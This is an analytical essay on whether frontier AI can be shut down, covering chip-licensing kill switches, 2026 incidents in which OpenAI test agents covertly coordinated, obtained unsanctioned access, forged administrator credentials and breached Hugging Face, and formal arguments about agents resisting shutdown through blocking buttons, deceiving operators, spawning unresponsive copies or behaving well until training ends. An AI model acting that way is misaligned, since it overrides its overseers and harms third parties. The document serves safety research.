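In a typical licensing scheme, a chip works only while it holds a valid licence and stops when the licence expires. The licence is a short message that a licensing body has signed with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature with a matching public key. Each request for a new licence can include a fresh random number that the new licence must repeat, so an owner can't reuse an old licence.

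The advantage is that a chip stops by default unless the licensing body renews its license, so nobody has to find the chip or get a signal through to it. This would restore the ability to stop even copies whose location nobody knew, provided they ran on licensed chips. The scheme would not cover chips sold before it began.

If licences were renewed monthly, a dangerous system might run for weeks after somebody decided to stop it. Hourly renewal would shorten that delay, but a fault at the licensing body could then stop AI services everywhere within an hour.

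An attacker could cause the same blackout deliberately. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, argued in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. Anyone who stole the secret key could license forbidden systems, and anyone who took over the licensing body could switch off the data centres of a rival or a hospital. Several of Vermeer's internet options depend on the same weakness, since they involve seizing or compromising the few organisations that everyone else has to trust.

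The events of July 2026 make this objection more serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own agents obtained the signing key of an internal software service and used it to forge administrator credentials. A licensing body would presumably guard its key much better. But an off switch for highly capable AI has to withstand attacks by such systems, and stealing the key is an obvious one.

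Dividing the authority to run a chip makes unauthorized use harder but sabotage easier. If a chip needed signatures from three separate bodies to run, a thief would need three keys to keep a forbidden system going, but a saboteur could shut down everyone's chips by disabling just one body. Designers have to choose which failure they fear more, and the choice may differ between a research cluster and a hospital.

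### Two shutdowns in the summer of 2026

Two events in 2026 tested the premises on real frontier models. They overlapped in time:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| June 12 | The US government bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5; Anthropic withdraws both from everyone |
| June 26 | The government loosens its restrictions on Mythos |
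| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flags odd network activity; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| June 30–July 1 | Anthropic restores access, then relaunches Fable 5 worldwide |
| July 5–7 | OpenAI takes a compromised internal service offline, adds protections and resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 9 | First recorded action in the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 13 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cuts off network access |
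| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI shuts down the responsible family of models, then finds and stops one more version |

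#### The June withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Perez explains that Fable's filters passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, while Anthropic offered Mythos, which had fewer restrictions, only to selected security teams and infrastructure operators. Three days after the public release, the government acted on a report that someone had found a way around Fable's filters.

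The US order used export-control law, which normally restricts the sale of sensitive technology abroad. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. It did not require a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, but Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

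REACH passed this test easily, although the company's control was cruder than the order required. A crude switch can still stop a system, but the added disruption of cutting everybody off gives people a reason to hesitate before using it.

The evidence on WILL is also favourable, although the decision came from outside. Anthropic thought the order was mistaken and would not have withdrawn the models on its own. At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, also under protest but without a binding order. Both companies accepted losses they considered unnecessary. It probably helped that the losses were brief, since people agree to a reversible shutdown much more easily than to a permanent one. Anthropic trained a new filter to block the reported technique, and Fable was back worldwide 19 days after the order.

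It is harder to say whether NOTICING held. If the government was right, people identified a danger within three days of the release. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. If the company was right, this was a false alarm, and frequent false alarms would weaken the WILL to act on a real one.

In its defence, Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the government was worried about. Those models stayed available, so if that ability was the danger, withdrawing two products did not remove it.

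#### The July intrusion

The OpenAI case began well before anyone outside the company was affected. During training runs in May, agents that were supposed to work separately started leaving each other notes on an internal software service. Late that month, an internal team saw some of this activity and also saw that the agents had internet access they weren't meant to have. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about this message board or understand its significance.

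A clearer warning came on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders linked it to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. When the service failed a week later, OpenAI took it offline and repaired it, but resumed testing on July 7.

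The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, started two days after that. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or one every 22 seconds on average. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's systems and took passwords and some internal data.

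Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts, and says that staff removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, but gives no time for the first alert. The agents moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alarms so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response. The last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday, July 13, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

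The safeguards on commercial AI models also hindered the defenders unexpectedly. They blocked requests to analyse the attack logs because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Open-weight models are the hardest case for REACH, but this one helped people understand an attack by other AI systems.

OpenAI still did not know that it was responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists the fact that the company did not know among the main findings. On July 19, an alert about the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network finally led to the answer. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, and Hugging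 Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

OpenAI recognised its own agents 11 days after the first recorded action against Hugging Face and 23 days after the June alert. Perez's "four days" is counted from Hugging Face's public disclosure. This delay is the strongest evidence in either case against the assumption that people would notice a problem. The company had signs of trouble for weeks, and different people knew different parts of what was happening.

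In OpenAI's defence, it was running the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI later ran the automatic review system from its commercial products on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The failure was therefore partly that OpenAI didn't use monitoring it already had. But gaps in monitoring matter most during internal tests, because companies test their most capable models internally before anyone else has them.

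REACH mostly held because OpenAI could stop the models controlling the agents, even though the agents were using outside computers. OpenAI started stopping the tests on July 19 and reported by July 23 that it had shut down all work with the responsible family of models. On July 29, it found another version that had seen little use. OpenAI had missed this version for six days while actively looking, which suggests that keeping a list of every running copy is harder than it sounds.

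Hugging Face's success shows that a victim can end an attack without knowing who is behind it. But the company could not stop the agents at their source, and they kept working against OpenAI's internal systems until July 19. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which people playing senior US officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was responsible emerged as a key need. Until responders know that, they don't know which system to shut down.

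Stopping the agents only partly solved the problem. After OpenAI stopped the tests, responders still had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. On July 19, agents running on a different model had used key material left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Switching off the earlier agents would not have removed that material.

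OpenAI was clearly willing to stop the model once it understood what had happened. On July 25 it halted all training and use of the model and its derivatives. It is less clear whether the June decision to let the test continue showed an unwillingness to stop, because the staff who made it had seen the activity but apparently did not know how serious it was. The model was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so stopping it inconvenienced no customers. The decision would have been harder if millions of people had relied on the system.

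### A record of 1,213 incidents

Two cases can't show how often people stop harmful AI systems, so Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. The May 2026 version contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003, but it predated the events of that summer.

Perez developed a method using 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The classifications covered whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Where the classifications differed, Perez applied rules fixed in advance, and personally decided the cases that involved agents or physical harm.

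AI was central in 1,213 of the incidents. In 972 of these, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the remaining 241 cases, the stop came from:

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A company's or other private body's decision | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 |

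The automatic cutoff is the closest of these to a literal kill switch, and it was the least common.

The 80 per cent should not be read as the failure rate of off switches, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a successful stop is less likely to make the news. Most of the incidents also involved harms such as deepfakes, defamation and biased decisions, while the unplug argument is about much graver dangers. The failure to shut down a flawed scoring program is weak evidence about whether people would shut down a system that threatened millions of lives.

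The definition of a stop is also difficult to apply. Perez does not count withdrawing a system after the harm is complete, so an incident in which a security robot ran into a small child counts as "no stop", although the shopping centre took its robots out of service within days. Yet Perez does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian, which also looks like a withdrawal after the event. Classifying cases like these differently could change the total.

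Perez also found that every incident could have been stopped, at least in principle. In 340 of the 972 cases where the system was not stopped, somebody had the means to stop it but did not use them. In another 506, the legal or institutional authority to stop it was missing, and the remaining 126 lacked the technology. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, is a typical example of the legal gap. People documented its errors and challenged it in court for years, but no institution halted it.

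This suggests that WILL is a bigger problem than REACH overall, but the reverse is true for the systems that matter most to the unplug argument. Authority was the missing element in 83 to 92 per cent of cases involving informational, social or economic harm, but in only 20 per cent of those involving physical harm and 14 per cent of those involving agents. Agents were also stopped more often than simpler tools, in 32 per cent of incidents against 18 per cent, though Perez warns that the classification of autonomy was among the least reliable.

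The totals for legal and technical gaps also need caution. The two models gave the same answer about what had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but about whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 per cent. Perez gives no agreement figure for the finer choice between a legal gap and a technical one. A fixed rule also classed harmful content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. A reader who thinks the main difficulty is detecting such content could reclassify many of those cases as technical gaps.

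The finding rests on 35 incidents. Thirty had a technical gap, but only six of those involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots. One of Perez's main examples of a technical gap is a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the white trailer from a bright sky. The car had brakes but no reliable way to detect the hazard, so the premise that failed was noticing, and a better off switch would not have helped.

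## Why an AI system might resist being switched off

NON-INTERFERENCE is the premise that an advanced AI system would do nothing to stop people from switching it off, just as a car that fails to detect a white trailer against a bright sky does nothing to stop its driver from braking. LeCun expected the premise to hold unless people built in an instinct for self-preservation, and Russell disagreed. Philosophers and computer scientists have since turned their disagreement into arguments precise enough to check, and both men turn out to be partly right.

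### From a goal to a reason to stay on

Russell's side relies on instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different goals call for the same means. Staying switched on is one such means because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", which he defined as tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. This definition does not involve feelings such as hunger or fear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in 2012, with a list of means that serve most goals: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, and acquiring technology and resources.

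Applied to an off switch, the argument goes like this:

1. An agent has a goal that it can advance by acting in the future.
2. If somebody switches it off, it can no longer act.
3. So for many goals, and in many situations, staying on makes success more likely.
4. An agent that picks its actions for their effect on its goal therefore has a reason to stay on, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.
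5. If it knows that people could switch it off, and can cheaply do something about that, it will.

An agent almost certainly achieves less once somebody has switched it off. The most doubtful step in the argument is the last one, that the agent will therefore resist. This assumes that the agent knows it can be switched off, is able to prevent it, and would lose less by resisting than by being switched off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of an agent with neither the knowledge nor the ability. MuZero doesn't know that people can shut it down and couldn't stop them, so they alone decide whether it keeps running. An agent that can browse the web, send messages and copy files might be able to prevent its shutdown.

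Words like "want" and "prefer" are shorthand in this literature. Thornley means only that an agent acts as if it wants something, the way a chess program acts as if it wants to checkmate its opponent.

### What blocking the switch is worth

Suppose a task is worth 10 points to an agent, and blocking its off switch takes 1 point's worth of time and effort. If somebody switches the agent off before it finishes, it gets nothing. If the chance of that is 30 per cent, leaving the switch alone yields 7 points on average, and blocking it yields 9.

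| Chance of shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Block the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 9 |
| 10% | 9 | 9 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 9 |

An agent does better by blocking its off-switch whenever the chance of shutdown, multiplied by the value of its task, is greater than the value it loses by blocking. If the task is worth 10 points and blocking loses the agent 1 point, it does better by blocking when the chance of shutdown is above 10 per cent. If the task is worth 100 points, the threshold falls to 1 per cent, so an agent with a more valuable task has reason to block the switch at a lower risk of shutdown.

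The example favours the argument by assuming that blocking always works. If people caught half of all attempts and shut the agent down each time, blocking would yield only 4 points, and the agent would do better to leave the switch alone even at a 30 per cent risk. Monitoring can therefore deter a calculating agent as well as inform its operators, at least until the agent becomes good at avoiding detection. The example also assumes that the agent cares only about the task, and most of the philosophical dispute is about that assumption.

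### Thornley's theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, call the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical". Several researchers have since tried to prove something. Thornley's version of the shutdown problem asks for an agent that meets three conditions:

- It shuts down when somebody presses a shutdown button.
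- It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
- It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

A program that does nothing meets every condition except competence. Thornley points out that safe but useless agents wouldn't solve the problem, because developers might build useful but unsafe ones instead. A 2015 paper on corrigibility had set further conditions, including that the agent tend to repair its shutdown button if the button breaks.

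In the setting of Thornley's First Theorem, an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent somebody from pressing it, or try to cause somebody to press it. The chance of a press might be 30 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 10 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to cause one. Thornley proves that the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to cause one if it prefers what it expects after a shutdown.

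This is close to the worked example, except that the agent gives up nothing by preventing a shutdown. The three options affect only the chance of a shutdown, so an agent that would rather stay on gains from even a tiny reduction in that chance.

The proof needs six assumptions. Five of them roughly require the agent to look at least one step ahead and have consistent preferences. For example, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it must prefer A to C. The sixth is that the agent is indifferent to whether it has tampered with the button, as long as everything else turns out the same. Thorstad argues against this assumption, which is a much more substantial claim about what the agent cares about.

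An agent could also escape the theorem by having no preference between shutting down and carrying on. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that this will be unusual among useful agents. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts might have a short run or a long one, with zero to five discoveries in either. To be useful, it has to prefer more discoveries to fewer when the runs are equally long. If its preferences are also complete, meaning that for any two outcomes it either prefers one or values them exactly equally, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Thornley has since proposed a design for agents with incomplete preferences.

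The Third Theorem reintroduces the sacrifices that tampering requires. Useful agents have to be patient, meaning they sometimes accept less now for more later. If the fact-finder would rather discover 101 facts in its second period than 50 in its first, it will also give up those 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up, so developers can't count on these sacrifices to deter it from tampering.

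Thornley doubts that the obvious remedy, training the agent to dislike tampering with its shutdown button, would give people real assurance. Trainers could lower the agent's reward each time it blocked someone's way to the button, until it stopped. But the agent might have learned only not to block people's way. It could still talk them out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, make a decoy button, or create a version of itself that doesn't respond to the button. Trainers could penalise every trick they thought of, but they would still be relying on having thought of them all.

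The aversion might also be too weak. In the worked example, an aversion worth 3 points lowers the value of blocking the switch from 9 to 6, which is less than the 7 the agent gets by leaving it alone. If the same agent later finds a task worth 100 points, leaving the switch alone yields 70 and blocking it yields 96, so an aversion that worked perfectly in training no longer stops the agent from blocking the switch.

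Thornley argues that nobody understood AI systems well enough to tell whether training would produce a narrow or feeble aversion. Proponents of the unplug argument conclude that there is no grave danger, so they have to show that the aversion would be sufficient, not just that it might be.

### Goals that training leaves open

Thornley starts with an agent that already has preferences, whereas DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what goals training is likely to produce. They build on a theorem from Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which covers many kinds of decision-making, including some that are far from optimal.

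An AI system's behaviour in training usually fits more than one goal. In the video game CoinRun, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. An agent pursuing the coin would have scored as well as one heading for the end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the trained agent ignored it and went to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent learns a goal at random from all those for which its behaviour in training was optimal.

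A trained agent may face a situation it never met in training, where one of its options is to shut down. Training never reached any of the states that could follow, so it didn't determine how much the agent values them. One possible goal gives 10 points for shutting down and 2 points for each visit to a certain room. If repeated visits are worth three visits after a discount for delay, staying on earns 6 points, so the agent shuts down. If the two values are swapped, shutting down earns 2 points and staying on earns 30, so the agent stays on. Both goals fit the training equally well, so the agent was as likely to learn one as the other.

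Swapping the two values does not always turn a goal that favours staying on into one that favours shutdown. If a goal gives 3 points for shutting down and 2 for each visit to a room, the agent stays on, because three visits earn 6 points. After the swap it still stays on, because three visits earn 9 points and shutting down earns 2. Goals that favour staying on outnumber the rest because an agent can collect a room's value repeatedly but can shut down only once. Krakovna and Kramar show that an agent that can reach *n* such rooms will avoid shutdown under at least *n* out of every *n* + 1 goals. That is at least half of goals with one room and at least 90 per cent with nine.

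They state their assumptions and ask for research on how likely these are to hold. Besides the random draw, they assume a patient agent, a new situation from which the agent can't get back to anything it saw in training, and no outcomes with negative value. The last assumption is easy to overlook. If carrying on could be worse than nothing, as it might be in a catastrophe, some agents would shut down to avoid it.

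How different the new situation is also matters. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) proves a more encouraging result for small changes. Suppose every near-optimal agent in one setting shuts down within a certain average number of steps. If the setting changes only slightly, agents close enough to optimal still shut down, and the limit on the average rises by just one step. For language models, the paper also bounds how much less likely a shutdown can become when inputs differ a little from those in testing.

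The one exception, which they call "playing dead", can arise when the new setting contains a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown, except that the agent can leave it. An arbitrarily small change can then turn an agent that always shut down into one that never does. Their result also requires an agent that people already know to be safe in the original setting, so it can extend their confidence to a new setting but can't show that the agent was safe to begin with. Together, the two papers give reason to worry about resistance mainly when a system is far from its training, but they don't establish how far from its training a given real system is.

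### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doesn't dispute the proofs, but he argues that each argument is missing something needed to show that it is difficult to build a competent agent that would shut down on request *when its actions would otherwise lead to existential catastrophe*. He also drops Thornley's rule that the agent must not cause a shutdown, since an agent on course to cause a catastrophe ought to encourage people to stop it.

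The argument from instrumental convergence considers goals one at a time, but an agent may have many. Staying on helps an agent fetch coffee, but it may not help an agent that also wants to respect its owner's wishes. In the worked example, a competing goal that counts blocking the switch as a loss of more than 2 points reverses the decision. So even if staying on is useful for most goals, we can't conclude that most agents will resist without knowing what their goals are and how much weight each has. Thorstad is right about this, and it is a serious gap in the popular form of the argument. But we would also need to know those weights to predict confidently that an agent will comply.

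In response to Thornley, Thorstad points out that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. An agent's preferences before a request may be a poor guide to its preferences afterwards. For example, when Thorstad's dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, the dog would rather eat it but drops it when told to.

People seldom ask for an emergency shutdown without a reason, so an agent that receives such a request should treat it as evidence that carrying on will do terrible harm. Suppose the agent in the worked example will certainly be switched off unless it blocks the switch. Blocking would ordinarily be worth 9 points, and not blocking would be worth 0. If the request persuades the agent that there is a 20 per cent chance of harm that it counts as a loss of 50, the expected loss of 10 reduces the value of blocking to minus 1, and the agent lets people switch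 it off. Tampering with the switch also now means defying a request. An agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between honouring a request and defying it, so the assumption about tampering fails.

This is Thorstad's best objection, and it works without any special engineering of the off switch. As he acknowledges, it requires an agent that gives weight to the harm. If the agent gives the harm zero points instead of 50, blocking is worth 9 again, however urgent the request. Russell had given Brooks much the same answer. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that goes on to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He compares the first kind to his dog, which sometimes disobeys him but isn't going to eat him. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggests, since people have had thousands of years to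 breed dogs and remain much better at planning than dogs are.

Thorstad objects to the random draw in Krakovna and Kramar's model. Someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if they have never seen one. In the model, past experience has no bearing on the snake, and stealing it is as likely as walking away. Thorstad argues that this conflicts with what researchers know about leading AI systems, which learn general features of situations and apply them, if imperfectly, to new ones. A system that has learned to honour shutdown requests in familiar cases may well honour them in unfamiliar ones too.

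The random draw does look wrong as a description of language models. How much that helps depends on how strongly training favours compliance. Suppose that for every goal that favours shutdown there are nine that don't, and that training makes the goal that favours shutdown ten times as likely as any single rival. The agent then shuts down about 53 per cent of the time. With ninety-nine rivals, the figure is about 9 per cent. These numbers are invented. A real estimate would require measuring how strongly training favours compliance and how many rival goals there are, and neither the theorem nor the snake provides those measurements. Thorstad accepts a related concern, that current training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and thinks that adding more could make them safer.

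His remaining objection, which applies to all the arguments, is that showing an AI would resist shutdown in some situations doesn't show it would resist when the alternative is catastrophe. Most things an agent might value, including human welfare and the satisfaction of human preferences, would suffer badly in a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to a similar idea about power. A state can seek power without wanting to obliterate every rival, because it may care at least a little about people elsewhere.

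A selection effect weakens this objection. An agent on course to cause a catastrophe either doesn't realise it or doesn't mind enough to stop. If it doesn't realise, a request to shut down is useful information, and Thorstad's account of how it should respond is persuasive. If it doesn't mind, it learns nothing from the request that would change its plans. Most agents would care about a catastrophe, but that is only limited reassurance about the ones that are about to cause one. How much reassurance depends on whether such an agent is more likely to be mistaken or indifferent, and none of the theorems addresses that.

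### An agent with random desires

Thorstad suspects that trained agents will care about the right things to some extent, but Gallow doesn't rely on that in *Instrumental Divergence*. Gallow grants Bostrom, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, then uses decision theory to work out what the agent would do.

Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would gain nothing by hoarding resources first. Similarly, staying on can be useful to an agent that has no good reason to resist being switched off. The bottom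 row of the table gave an example, in which blocking the switch set back the agent's goal more than the risk of shutdown justified.

Gallow proves that in a one-off choice between any two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either, so we should give no better than even odds that it will act to promote its own survival. This is a good answer to Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence, but it is much less useful to someone who wants to rely on an off switch, because even odds of resistance would be alarming.

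Gallow gets even odds from random desires, while Krakovna and Kramar get 90 per cent or more from random goals, because they randomise different things. Krakovna and Kramar's agent assigns values to single states and can return to a good one repeatedly, so it can collect more reward the longer it runs. Gallow assigns a separate random value to each complete way the world could go, including what the agent chooses to do, so a world in which the agent lets people switch it off might score highly for its own sake. Gallow notes that earlier formal work often left such desires out, and Thornley's assumption about tampering excludes something similar. It isn't obvious which model is closer to a trained system, because a system that earns reward over many steps looks more like Krakovna and Kramar's agent, while one that has learned rules about how to behave looks more like Gallow's.

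Gallow does find that rationality alone biases a random agent towards acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that give it more choices later. Defenders of instrumental convergence can argue that, because an agent that is off has no further choices, a preference for having more of them should often favour staying on. Gallow accepts that the two may overlap in particular decisions. A tendency to preserve its desires could also lead an agent to resist being shut down for retraining.

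Other philosophers dispute even that. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality about means doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the standard accounts don't support his frightening conclusions.

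### How defenders can reply

A commenter on Southan, Ward and Semler's paper argued that, whatever rationality requires, developers will probably build AI systems with self-preserving preferences, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't. This replaces the claim that any intelligent agent would converge on self-preservation with a prediction about the kind of agent companies are likely to make. Gallow's results about random desires don't apply to this prediction.

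A more developed reply to Thorstad's point that training shapes behaviour is that training could reinforce the wrong goal while producing the right behaviour, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes. Like the planning system that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, a highly capable system with misaligned aims would behave well for as long as it had to, in this case until it recognised that training was over. Until then, its good behaviour would earn high rewards, which would strengthen the aims that had led it to seek them. On this account, a long record of obeying shutdown requests would not distinguish an agent that respects them from one that is waiting for training to end.

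This makes it hard to infer safety from good behaviour. But the scenario assumes a system that already has broad misaligned aims and understands its own training well enough to act on that knowledge. It also describes a possible outcome without showing how often it would occur. The snake example is somewhat relevant here too, because if models generally learn the ordinary meaning of what people teach them, obedience that conceals a different aim should be the exception.

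*The Veto Variable* (2026), which is about human override as a cost to an agent, distinguishes fairly accurately between what researchers have shown and what they haven't. They have proved or measured power-seeking for optimal agents under certain distributions of possible goals, for learned goals under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, and in small grid-like game worlds. Whether trained frontier models internally represent shutdown as a cost is still an open empirical question. Turner, who led the work on the original power-seeking theorems, has cautioned that reward is not what trained systems optimise, so it is risky to infer their behaviour from that of ideal agents.

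LeCun was therefore wrong to think that self-preservation has to be built in. An agent with no survival instinct can still resist shutdown, and doing so can be rational, depending on its goals and what it stands to lose. Russell went too far in saying that a superintelligent machine *will* protect its switch, because the theorems don't show that a trained model is likely to have goals that would lead it to do so. But anyone who relies on the unplug argument still needs a reason to expect a capable system to leave its switch alone, and that reason has to come from how developers design the system or how it behaves when people try to stop it.

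## Designs for systems that accept being switched off

To make NON-INTERFERENCE hold, a developer has to remove a capable agent's reason to interfere with its off switch, or outweigh that reason with a stronger one. Armstrong (2010) tried the first approach in *Utility indifference*. The paper describes an AI whose motives nobody fully knows, and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of defection. This gives little protection, because the AI only has to get control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposes making the AI indifferent to the explosives, so that it gains nothing by tampering with them.

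### Paying an agent to stop

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, put that idea into mathematical form and set out what a cooperative agent would have to do. A corrigible agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, so any new agents it creates must be corrigible too.

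They then studied the off switch as a small model of the larger problem. The agent acts, the programmers press a button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one scoring rule, possibly flawed, for the agent's ordinary work and another that rewards shutting down. The programmers must combine the two so that the agent shuts down after a press, has no reason to prevent or cause one, builds only helpers that also obey the button, and otherwise does its job.

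The obvious combination is a fixed reward for shutting down, but the agent's behaviour depends on the size of the reward. The agent in the earlier example has a 10-point task, a 30 per cent chance of shutdown, and a way to block the button that uses up 1 point. If the reward is less than about 6.7 points, the agent still does better by blocking the button. If it is more than about 11.4, the agent does better by using a point to make somebody press it. Between those figures it leaves the button alone, but this safe range narrows as tampering takes fewer points, and moves whenever the agent's prospects change. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and then has much more to lose from a shutdown.

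Setting the reward for being switched off too high may be more dangerous than setting it too low. An agent that can't reach its own off button might deliberately do something harmful to make its programmers press it.

Soares and colleagues therefore examined a variant of Armstrong's technique in which the reward adjusts itself. After a press, the agent gets its score for shutting down plus a correction:

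correction = (expected score from ordinary work if nobody presses) − (expected score from shutting down if somebody does)

The agent now expects the same total whether or not it is shut down. In the example, a shutdown is always worth 10 points, so leaving the button alone yields 10 and blocking it yields 9, however likely a shutdown is. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press and won't give up any of its ordinary score to change the chance of a press.

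Unfortunately, the agent also won't give up anything to keep its off switch working. Suppose it is writing software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery halt on command would take slightly longer. It leaves that feature out, because the correction compensates for whatever the agent would lose in a botched shutdown.

The agent also behaves as if nobody will ever press the button, which can lead it to press the button itself. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction would give the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm. A more capable agent without access to its button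 might commit itself to doing damage whenever things went badly, so that people would shut it down.

Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this second fault, but that the neglect of the off switch was fairly central to the method. They were no more hopeful about penalties for deception, which they compared to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They also noted that shutdown is hard to define for an agent with work in progress. If the agent is halfway through a building, stopping all its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling everything could take days. They concluded that the problem remained "wide-open".

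With compensation, the agent's incentives stay the same whether people press the button for good reasons, for bad reasons or at random. The method depends much more on the agent, which has to pursue exactly the score its programmers wrote and forecast that score accurately. Developers can't write a score directly into a language model, so they have to train the model and hope that it learns what they meant.

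*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a later fix called causal indifference. Roughly, it scores the agent as though someone outside had set the button to pressed or unpressed, regardless of what the agent did beforehand. The agent then has no reason to influence the button but has a reason to prepare for either case, so it would include the halt command in the machinery's software. It still has no reason to make sure people are well informed when they decide. If it noticed a gas leak that would make its operators stop the work, it need not mention the leak.

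### Learning through interruptions

Agents that learn by trial and error pose another problem because they also learn from being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong behind the "big red button" headlines, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for staying inside to sort boxes and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time that it goes outside, it rains and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. By the same process, a robot that could reach its red button might learn to disable it.

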